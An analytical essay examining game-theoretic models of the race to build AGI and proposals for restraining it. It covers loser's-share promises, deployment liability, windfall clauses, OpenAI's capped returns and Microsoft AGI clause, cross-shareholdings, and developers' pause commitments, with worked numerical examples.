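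The result depends on what happens to a player that waits. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first keeps the peace and loses nothing. With the same numbers, the threshold for a first strike would be 3.75 and would rise with *D*. In the AGI model, the rival deploys if the player doesn't, and its system is just as likely to be unsafe, so the player cannot prevent deployment by waiting.

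This fits the autumn of 2026 imperfectly. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed training new models while they had close rivals, which is hard to explain if danger has no effect on developers' decisions. However, the model covers only the decision to deploy a finished AGI, when the prize for going first would be much larger. Waiting allows more safety research in Tan's model, but the thresholds compare leading and following at a single moment, and he leaves the best time to deploy to later work.

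### A promise that rivals half believe

Sharing changes the preemption threshold because it makes following more attractive and leading less so. In the example, a share of 0.4 raises both thresholds to 6.25 and closes the gap. The two players together also begin to gain from deployment at 6.25, counting each one's loss in a catastrophe.

Tan treats *S* as a share that the follower will certainly receive. As an added illustration that is not in his paper, suppose that the winner has promised 0.4 and both players think there is an even chance that it will pay, whichever of them wins. The effective share is then 0.2, and the gap reopens:

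| Promised share | Belief that the winner will pay | Effective share | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 0 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.4 | 50 per cent | 0.2 | 2.08 | 4.69 |
| 0.4 | 100 per cent | 0.4 | 6.25 | 6.25 |

The half-believed promise makes both players wait for a more valuable AGI. But the range of values in which they deploy at a loss moves upwards and widens slightly, from 2.5 without any promise to about 2.6. A player that fully intends to pay, and doubts only its rival, would do little better, so honest developers can still race each other at a loss. Such a player would prefer to lead once *V* passed about 3.13, but would not expect to gain from leading until *V* reached 6.25.

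Developers might make up for the doubt by promising more. If the winner promises half the value, its rival has to be only 80 per cent sure of receiving it for the effective share to reach 0.4. But a winner has more to gain by breaking a larger promise, so the rival has more reason to doubt it. Greater danger also leaves less room for doubt. If *D* were 100, players would need an effective share of about 0.49 to close the gap, and a promise of half would work only if they were about 98 per cent sure of it. Safer technology leaves more room for doubt. With *D* back at 10, even the effective share of 0.2 is enough if the AGI is at least 97 per cent likely to be safe.

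A developer may race because it believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, and a promise of money does not remove this motive. The catastrophe then no longer cancels out, and the developer has an extra reason to go first, worth *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. Tan calls this the saviour premium and attributes this way of thinking to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In the example, if a developer thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, the premium is 1, which covers the whole cost of deploying. The developer would rather go first even if the AGI were worth almost nothing to it, and even if it were certain that its rival would share the proceeds equally. If both developers think this way, both hurry, although at least one of them is wrong about which system is safer.

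To reassure such a developer, its rival would have to let it check the rival's safety work or have a say in when the rival deploys. An agreement to share only profits would not reassure it.

### Making the leader liable

Tan's other remedy is to make deployment more expensive for the leader alone. A regulator would require a developer to deposit a large sum, for example with an independent custodian, before deploying. The developer would lose the money if it deployed its AGI without an independent safety certificate. The penalty has to apply at deployment rather than after a catastrophe, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it.

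If the penalty is *K*, the preemption threshold with no sharing becomes (*I* + (1 − π)*K*)/π. The follower does not face the penalty, so it does not cancel out. Tan finds that *K* must be twice *D* to make the leader count the whole loss to both players. In the example, *K* is 20, which raises the threshold to 6.25, the same as with a fully believed share of 0.4.

This closes the gap for the two players together. The leader may still expect to lose if *V* is only a little above 6.25, because it faces the penalty as well as the catastrophe, but a forfeited deposit is not a loss to the world. The formula applies the penalty only when the AGI is unsafe, so it assumes that the certifier can tell safe systems from unsafe ones, which nobody can yet do reliably for an AGI.

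Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. He thinks the rule would be more useful for serious accidents that people would survive, and that even a smaller sum would help. A penalty can also make up for doubt about whether the winner will share. In the example, when the effective share is 0.2, a penalty of only 10 brings the preemption threshold to 6.25. But liability alone does not reduce the winner's prize, and a developer that expected to dominate the world might willingly forfeit its deposit.

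A government could impose this kind of liability on companies within its borders, and perhaps on foreign companies that want to do business there, but states would have to accept it voluntarily. Kapelko objects that Tan's remedies all need someone with the power to coerce the players, and proposes a voluntary alternative in which an intermediary arranges for developers to share computing power and data, then spends its fees on safety research. The research could eventually raise π enough to close the gap, but only if it did not also speed up the race.

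### Could fear of catastrophe be enough?

Other researchers argue that a large enough danger would allow rivals to hold back. Katzke and Futerman's assurance game is one version of this view. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, shows when a race between two states is an assurance game and when it is a prisoner's dilemma.

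In their model, each state either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower state's chance falls to *x*, which is less than 0.5. Both states suffer a loss *c* if either accelerates.

A state that accelerates alone improves its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*, so its expected gain before the loss is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than the loss, *c*, and in an assurance game if it is less.

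The loser's share enters through *B*. Suppose that the prize is 100, the winner has promised 40, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10:

| Belief that the winner will pay | *A* − *B* | Gain from accelerating alone, before the loss of 10 | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 100 | 20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50 per cent | 60 | 12 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 62.5 per cent | 50 | 10 | On the border |
| 100 per cent | 20 | 4 | Assurance game |

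Here the game the states are playing depends on how much they doubt the winner's promise. Two states that were 70 per cent sure that the winner would keep its promise could both keep holding back, provided that each trusted the other to do the same. If their confidence fell to 50 per cent, each would accelerate even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the states choose a single pace and keep to it over many rounds, with AGI arriving at an unpredictable time. Until it arrives, both states earn something from their existing AI each round. Restraint is easier to sustain if it earns them more in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. With the numbers above and no sharing, if the chance of AGI is 10 per cent each round, restraint holds only if a state earns at least 1.1 more per round by holding back with its rival than by accelerating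 alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 10 more. So an agreement that is easy to keep when AGI seems distant may fail as AGI gets close, unless sharing has made the final prize less important.

The model treats companies as instruments of their states and assumes both states see the same risks and rewards. It also assumes *c* is the same whether one state accelerates or both do. If two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, a state still has a reason to hold back after its rival has accelerated.

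*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* includes an effect of that kind. Each of two states chooses to race or pause, and a win carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe only if the winner raced. A state that pauses still has some chance of winning, so it can lower the danger even if its rival races. The loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, which plays the same role as enmity. The harm from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

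In the model, if the loser gets nothing, two equally capable states that are fairly certain what it takes to build superintelligence both race when *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause when it is above about 8.9. Between these values they are in an assurance game. If the loser can instead count on 30 per cent of what the winner gets, the assurance game begins at about 0.8 and both pause above about 5.9. If it thinks there is an even chance of receiving that 30 per cent, the figures are about 1.2 and 7.4. Sharing therefore reduces the danger that states must perceive before they are willing to pause, but an even chance of not receiving the share halves the reduction.

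These figures change when one state is ahead. The leader may then prefer to pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this, though a laboratory game with small stakes is weak evidence of how a government would behave. The game's payoffs also show how risk can create a dilemma. Before any risk is counted, two players who are always unsafe earn 68 each, compared with 59 each for two who are always safe. Once the accumulated risk of losing everything passes about 13 per cent, both players would be better off if both were safe, yet each still earns more in every round by being unsafe.

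### Does the loser's share matter at all?

The August 2026 post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* challenges the importance of sharing. In its model, nothing happens if both sides pause, and a side that builds superintelligence alone is certain to get there first. The race becomes an assurance game once the probability of doom exceeds 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is how many times worse doom is than winning is good. This threshold does not depend on the loser's payoff. It is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad.

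A side that trusts its rival to pause has no fear of losing, so it compares only a gamble on winning with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. This is a fair point about a complete and permanent halt, but under an agreement only to go slowly, somebody still wins eventually, as in the RAND model, so the loser's share matters again.

Even for a complete halt, the loser's share affects how much the two sides need to trust each other. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, doom is worth −9 and the probability of doom is 20 per cent. A side should then pause only if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If a credible promise raised the value of losing to 0 without reducing the winner's payoff, the threshold would fall to 29 per cent. Developers that cannot easily check on one another would find this lower threshold much easier to meet.

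The crossover is also only as reliable as the estimate of how bad doom would be compared with winning. One reader of the post objected that leaders might hope superintelligence would save them from ageing and death. Such leaders would value winning very highly and might keep racing at levels of risk that would horrify others.

### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. In RAND's model, both states suffer *c* if either accelerates. Once a state's rival has accelerated, *c* no longer affects that state's decision, just as the catastrophe doesn't in Tan's model, so the state accelerates however large *c* is. Tan similarly replies to Abraham and colleagues that they study the choice before a race begins, whereas he assumes that the race is under way and the rival will continue regardless.

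Two conditions therefore separate the camps. Danger can restrain a developer if its rival might also hold back, and if the shared loss is greater than what the developer expects to gain by racing alone. It cannot restrain a developer whose rival will build an equally dangerous system regardless. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, a state thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. It also thinks that if it refrains, there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. If it came to believe that the rival's chance was only 5 per cent, it would refrain, although the technology would be no safer.

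Adding danger to a model that starts as a prisoner's dilemma may therefore change the outcome, but need not. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make their rivalry worse, but cumulative risks to both countries could create conditions for cooperation.

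Developers can also slow down in the middle of a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both companies' profits. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and if it is high, only pacing is.

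The catastrophe doesn't cancel out here because the company in front determines how dangerous the technology is, and can reduce the danger by stopping until safety research or its rival catches up. Suppose two companies are level, and their profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced and by 10 per cent a year if they kept pace with safety research. Keeping pace is worth more to both if racing carries a constant disaster risk above 10 per cent a year.

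Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the older model, *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing rivals' capabilities usually made the race more dangerous. The results differ because the older model has no later moves in which to punish a cheat. Openness would therefore be more useful to developers that have an agreement to enforce than to those that don't.

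This is the most encouraging of the models for companies in 2026, whose chief executives have publicly supported slowing down. But the race it describes never produces a final winner, because both companies keep earning profits until a disaster occurs and neither can get so far ahead that the other can no longer respond. The model shows how companies might restrain one another during the race, but not why a winner would keep its promises afterwards.

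### How much of the speed comes from the prize

If the prize for coming first is a small part of why developers hurry, even a fully believed promise to share it would do little to slow them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of each company ignoring the harm its speed could do to its rivals. In the main scenario, three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them there in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The speed that would be best for the three together takes 69 months, with a 4 per cent chance.

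Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90 per cent of the gap between these two risks, or 69 per cent if racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead. It closes less of the gap if the companies already take the harm to their rivals into account. Averaged over both orders in which these two changes can be made, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the more dangerous scenario and 44 per cent in the other.

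These percentages are less certain than they look. Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. That strength therefore includes anything else that might hurry them, such as pressure from investors or a belief that their own AI is safer. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The model still gives good reason to expect that auditing safety would not slow companies down if it left the prize for speed unchanged.

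Gan's model also suggests a kind of sharing that does not depend on the winner keeping a promise. If every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all three companies in the model would slow to the speed that is best for them together. Real companies would publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published. But because the companies would be sharing during the race, each could stop publishing as soon as another did.

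## Promises to share the winnings

The most detailed plan for sharing the winnings is the windfall clause, a contract committing AI companies to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative advance in AI could have produced them. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that companies sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits.

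### What a signatory would owe

The payment depends on a company's yearly profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. It works like an income tax, with a higher rate on each further band of profit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested preliminary rates. The table applies them to a company that makes $2 trillion when gross world product is $100 trillion:

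| Band of profit, as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in the band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | 0 per cent | $100 billion | $0 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent | $900 billion | $9 billion |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent | $1,000 billion | $200 billion |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $2,000 billion | $209 billion |

A company with a profit of $2 trillion owes $209 billion, or about 10 per cent of that profit. If the world economy were ten times larger, the same profit would be a smaller share of it, and the company would owe only $10 billion. The 1 per cent band raises little money, but it shows whether a signatory will pay, before the large sums fall due. No rate exceeds 50 per cent, so a company always gains by earning more.

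The money would go to humanity broadly, and particularly to addressing the harm that AI does, for example by retraining people who lose their jobs. O'Keefe and colleagues left open who would distribute it. They concede that a tax on windfall profits might be better overall, but a tax needs a political majority, and the revenue from most taxes stays in the country that collects it.

The clause reserves nothing for the companies that lost the race. In Tan's example, the range of deployments at a loss disappeared only once the follower itself was sure of 40 per cent of the prize. Under the suggested rates, a winner would not pay out 40 per cent to anyone until its profit reached about 32 per cent of gross world product.

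Companies might sign early because the promise has a low expected cost while a windfall is still unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it earned that much, it would owe $488 billion a year, but after discounting at 10 per cent a year and allowing for the low probability, they put the expected cost at about $650 million. That is about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. American courts judge such decisions by what managers could expect at the time, so the promise should be lawful even if it later proves very expensive. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion.

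The expected cost of the promise rises steeply as the winnings get closer. If the same payments were about ten years away and the company had a 10 per cent chance of owing them, the promise would cost it roughly $200 billion. The leading companies of 2026 would therefore give up far more by signing than they would have in 2019.

### Would companies sign, and would they slow down?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, in which companies trade safety for speed. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Each company also has a "donation enmity", *d*, which measures how much less it values donating winnings than keeping them. If *d* is 0, a donated dollar is as good to the company as a dollar kept, and if *d* is 1, it is as bad as a disaster.

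Everyone gets the same benefit from the donated part, whoever wins, so companies compete only for the rest. The clause therefore multiplies their enmity towards each other, *e*, by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

and multiplies the value of winning by 1 − τ*d*. Companies gain from the safer race but lose some of the prize.

Bova and colleagues' main example has two companies, *e* at 0.5 and μ, the maximum capability, at 2. The companies decide whether to sign before they know how capable they are, and race once everyone knows. With *d* at 0.3, their formulas give these results:

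| Share pledged (τ) | Chance of disaster | Expected value to each company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 per cent | 0.58 |
| 10 per cent | 21 per cent | 0.59 |
| 50 per cent | 14 per cent | 0.62 |
| 100 per cent | 0 per cent | 0.70 |

Companies do best by pledging everything. They then have no reason to cut corners, and each is sure of a benefit worth 0.70 whichever of them wins. They would sign such a pledge as long as *d* was no higher than about 0.42. But a pledge of 10 per cent, which is close to what the company with the $2 trillion profit would owe, hardly makes the race safer. The suggested rates are too low to slow developers down much, though they might do a lot for people who lose their jobs.

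Companies are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have less to lose. With five companies and both *e* and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster without a clause is 83 per cent. Each company would then pledge everything, even if it valued donated money only a thirtieth as much as money it kept.

How much rivals value a winner's donations depends on who chooses the causes. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* warns that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of AI companies and so concentrate power further. If a winning chief executive could direct hundreds of billions of dollars to favourite causes, rivals might value those donations very little. An independent distributor that all signatories accepted in advance would reduce this problem.

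Bova and colleagues also ask whether companies would want to leave the agreement once they knew who was ahead. Suppose the leader is 0.25 ahead, so that without a clause its AI would have a 50 per cent chance of being safe. With *d* still at 0.3, a full pledge is worth 0.70 to the leader, compared with 0.50 without a clause, so it would rather stay. However, a pledge of 59 per cent would be enough to make the race completely safe and would be worth 0.82 to the leader, so it would press for weaker terms, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

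They conclude that companies would rarely want to back out, so an early clause is credible. This is too optimistic, because a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead has enough of a lead to choose complete safety without a clause, and a full pledge lowers the value of winning from 1 to 0.70. In their main example, the leader is that far ahead 56 per cent of the time, and these leaders are also the most likely to win the race.

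The model assumes that the winner pays, although a company that already has a safe AGI gains no further safety by paying. Bova and colleagues recognise that a winner might refuse or even disrupt legal proceedings, and they hope that the benefits of signing will lead companies to find a way to bind themselves. They also suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. This protects signatories from being undercut, but it means one company can block the arrangement by refusing to sign.

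### What a court could order

John Bridge, who was a law student when he studied the clause under English law, doubts that the courts could enforce it. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, he considers two remedies, damages (money to compensate for the breach) and specific performance (a court order making the company do what it promised).

Damages are likely to be too low if the company breaks the contract before it makes windfall profits. The court would have to estimate the chance of those profits, and would award nothing for them if it considered them "remote speculation". A judge might well take that view of a claim that one company was about to earn more than 1 per cent of gross world product. Most of the evidence for the claim would be in the company's own files.

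Courts have discretion over whether to order specific performance. English courts refuse it if the other side gave nothing in return for the promise. They may also refuse it for a promise to pay money because damages seem adequate, and they will not order it if that would make a company break a contract with a third party that acted in good faith.

If the winner broke its promise, the other party to the contract, perhaps a foundation set up to distribute the money, could sue. Members of the public who might have benefited would normally have to rely on that party to sue, and so would a rival that had slowed down because it trusted the clause, unless the contract gave the rival its own right to enforce it.

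A company could also move the profits out of the counterparty's reach. In Bridge's example, a shareholder believes that one of the company's divisions has an 80 per cent chance of triggering the clause, but few others know this. The company sells the division to a company that never signed the agreement, in return for shares in the buyer, which it hands to its own shareholders. Through those shares, the old shareholders still own the valuable technology, but the company bound by the clause does not. To undo the sale, the counterparty would have to prove what the division was worth, that the company broke its obligations deliberately or negligently, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. Courts can disregard a sham buyer, but a sale to a real company at a plausible price would be much harder to challenge.

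Bridge concludes that a company would usually gain by breaking the contract. Suppose the company owes $209 billion and would spend $5 billion fighting the case. If a court can order it to pay only what it already owes, refusing to pay is cheaper unless its chance of losing is at least about 98 per cent. This calculation leaves out interest and the company's reputation. A contract could set a larger penalty, but English courts refuse to enforce penalties that are out of all proportion to the claimant's legitimate interest.

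O'Keefe and colleagues think careful drafting, with monitoring, could close some of the loopholes, though they admit it could not stop a company that deliberately ignored its obligations. Bridge suggests giving the company something in return for its promise and letting a panel of experts value the claim. However, the company would press for sceptics on the panel and would know more about its own progress than any expert on it. Bridge's objection is also much weaker once the profits have appeared in the accounts, because a court would no longer have to speculate about them. A promise to pay would be considerably stronger if the contract also banned the sale of important technology unless the buyer signed too, and gave the counterparty regular access to the company's records.

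A company earning $2 trillion a year would have more to spend than most governments, but a court could still freeze its bank accounts, seize its data centres and jail its managers for contempt, provided that officials carried out the orders. A government that depends on the company may not want officials to do so, particularly if it fears that the company will leave. The company could also offer to finance the government in return for a change in the law. The other party to the contract would be safest if the contract fell under the courts of a large country where the company had most of its data centres, since these are difficult to move.

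### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI adopted a rule with a similar purpose in 2019, when it created a company, controlled by its original nonprofit, that could take outside investment. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in (OpenAI, 2019). In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose mission was to make AGI benefit all of humanity. OpenAI expected to owe its investors and employees only a small part of what it would create if it succeeded. It also warned that "we may update our implementation as the world changes".

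OpenAI removed the cap on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, everyone now holds ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

Whether the nonprofit lost by this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that investors and employees could have received up to $1 trillion before reaching their caps:

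| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's 26 per cent, before any extra shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In *Built to benefit everyone*, the chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor (2025), stressed that the nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". This is an advantage if OpenAI is only moderately successful. But a sharing rule is meant to divide an enormous prize, and the nonprofit gave up most of its claim to a prize that large. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, calls the change expropriation and expects that nobody will honour the promise of extra shares either.

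According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), state law has the attorney general act for the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the company's directors, and that a safety committee could stop the release of models. Delaware's attorney general also hired independent financial advisers, but did not insist on keeping the cap.

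OpenAI did this while it was still in the race and needed money to stay in it. The Japanese investor SoftBank had made half of a $40 billion investment depend on the restructuring. A sharing rule can therefore fail years before anyone wins, because developers need money from investors who want the profits for themselves. Rivals may have lost little reassurance, since the cap included no direct promise to them, but the case should make them doubt any rule that the company and its investors can rewrite.

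### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest corporate investor, contained a rule that reaching AGI would trigger. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology in 2019, but these did not extend to AGI. This was meant to keep an AGI out of the hands of a commercial investor. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the rule through its later versions:

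| Date | Test for AGI | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter described systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Its licence covered only technology from before AGI |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | Reaching AGI would still end its rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it | It would lose its exclusive rights, and its access to research methods if these had not already expired in 2030 |
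| April 2026 | None | None |

The profit test was easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measured commercial success. A developer might make $100 billion without an AGI, or have one long before it made that much. The expert panel better addressed the problem of a winner deciding for itself whether its obligation had begun, but by then much less depended on the decision. According to Lockwood's summary of the October terms, "research" excluded the models' architectures and weights, to which Microsoft kept its rights.

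In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged, but on 27 April they abandoned both. Under the current terms (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider.

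Both companies had commercial reasons to avoid a dispute over one word, which could have upset their planned investments worth many billions of dollars. OpenAI also wanted to work with Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in it. Microsoft hinted that it might contest that deal but took no legal action, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft has benefited from the relationship, earning $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of its total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

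This history partly supports the use of contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement rather than breaking it, and OpenAI had to offer something in return for Microsoft's consent. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A party with a clear legal right and good lawyers could make OpenAI bargain, at least while OpenAI needed that party.

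The public was supposed to benefit from the original rule but was not a party to the contract, so the two companies could remove the rule without asking anyone who represented the public. Rival developers would be just as exposed if they relied on a promise between a company and its investors. They would be safer as parties to the contract, with a right to veto any change that reduced their share.

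### Owning part of the winner

Developers could instead own shares in one another from the start. Suppose two equally capable companies each own 27 per cent of the other, about the size of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. If one wins a prize of 100 and the other has nothing else, the winner's other shareholders get 73 and the loser gets 27. In the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, with μ at 1 and neither company knowing its own or its rival's capability, enmity falls from 1 to 0.63 and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to about 21 per cent. The calculation assumes that the companies care only about money and trust that the shares will keep their value.

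The advantage over a pledge is that the loser already owns its share when the race ends, so the winner does not have to hand anything over and would have to act to take the share away. The loser would also have allies, because it is hard to cheat one shareholder without either cheating the others or openly treating it differently. Nick Bostrom makes a related point about his plan to open AGI companies to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. *Open Global Investment* summarises his view that the plan is robust because it relies on well-tested property rights. A windfall clause could gain some of this strength by giving its beneficiaries shares instead of cash. Bridge thinks that an English court would be more willing to order a company to issue a unique class of shares than to make a payment.

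Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI and has also invested in Anthropic. Microsoft (2026) reported a gain of $3.2 billion on the Anthropic investment in a single quarter. Owning part of both leaders gives Microsoft a reason not to mind which of them wins. OpenAI and Anthropic would need stakes in each other to have the same reason, because Microsoft's holdings do not give either company a share in the other's success.

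A winner could still try to reduce the loser's stake. If it has 100 shares, of which the loser owns 27, it could issue 900 more and leave the loser with 2.7 per cent. The loser is not harmed if buyers pay what the new shares are worth, because it then owns a smaller part of a richer company. But selling the shares cheaply to the winner's own managers or friends would amount to confiscation. The winner could also stop paying dividends, license the AGI for almost nothing to a company its managers own, or force the loser to sell before outsiders understand what the shares are worth. Agreements can forbid these methods, for instance by giving the loser the right to buy new shares on the same terms as anyone else and a veto over transfers of important technology. Courts regularly deal with such disputes, so they would have more experience to draw on than with a windfall clause.

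These protections assume that the winner's managers still obey the courts and the board. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that a chief executive in control of an AGI might outwit the largest shareholders or "simply start ignoring their demands". Shares would then be worth no more than a pledge. Even if the winner respects shareholders' rights, they are entitled only to part of the profits and have no automatic right to use the AGI or decide what it does.

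Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of an antitrust investigation may deter American companies from working together even on safety. Regulators would have more reason to object to large stakes in a direct rival, because such stakes are meant to make companies care less about beating each other. The companies would probably need their government's approval first.

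States cannot buy shares in one another, but China could in principle own part of an American developer, and the United States part of a Chinese one. Each government could still freeze or seize the other's holding, as Western governments froze the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. If the two stakes were of similar value, the threat of retaliation in kind would deter seizure during the race. Once one country's developer had won, however, that country could seize the other's stake and lose little of value if the other retaliated.

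## Promises to slow down, stop or assist the leader

Developers have also promised to restrain themselves while the race is still on. Such promises should be easier to enforce than a promise to share the winnings, because rivals can still retaliate. But the developer that makes the promise usually decides for itself whether the time has come to keep it:

| Promise | What triggers it | Who decides |
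|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018): stop competing with another project and assist it | A safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to AGI first | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first scaling policy (2023): pause | Its models become too dangerous for its safeguards | Anthropic |
| Seoul commitments (2024): do not develop or deploy a model | The company cannot keep severe risks within limits it has set itself | The company |
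| Anthropic's revised policy (2026): delay development | Anthropic leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic's leaders |
| Anthropic's offer of June 2026: slow down or pause | Other leading developers verifiably do the same | Nobody yet |

None of these promises carries a penalty of its own. A developer that broke one would lose some trust, and perhaps some staff and customers. California has added a small legal penalty. Since January 2026, its law SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the safety policies they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still withdraw a promise without being fined if it publishes the revised policy and its reasons for the change.

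### Assisting the leader

OpenAI wrote its charter because it feared that late in the race nobody would have time for adequate precautions. It left the details of its promise to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

The idea is sound. As Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests, a leader with one rival fewer can usually afford to be more careful.

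However, OpenAI would have to judge its rival's values and chances of success, and it would have an incentive to rate both low. The promise is also hard to apply when the leading companies are level, as they were at the end of 2026, because all of them may be close to AGI with no obvious one to assist. OpenAI was a nonprofit without shareholders when it wrote the charter, but its present shareholders would lose heavily if it gave up the race. Anthropic and Google have made no matching promise, so OpenAI could not expect the same help in return. OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause.

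### Policies that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready, but it never announced such a pause. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached a higher level, so it switched on the stronger safeguards it had prepared. The promise may therefore have done some good by giving Anthropic a deadline for its safety work.

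Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero (2026), *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This is the reasoning of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who does worst by holding back alone.

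Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described Anthropic's old approach as tying the company to the mast, as Ulysses had his sailors do to him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, Anthropic could untie itself, and it did so once it thought the promise had become too burdensome. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticises the company for giving up hard commitments but credits it with doing so openly instead of quietly breaking them later.

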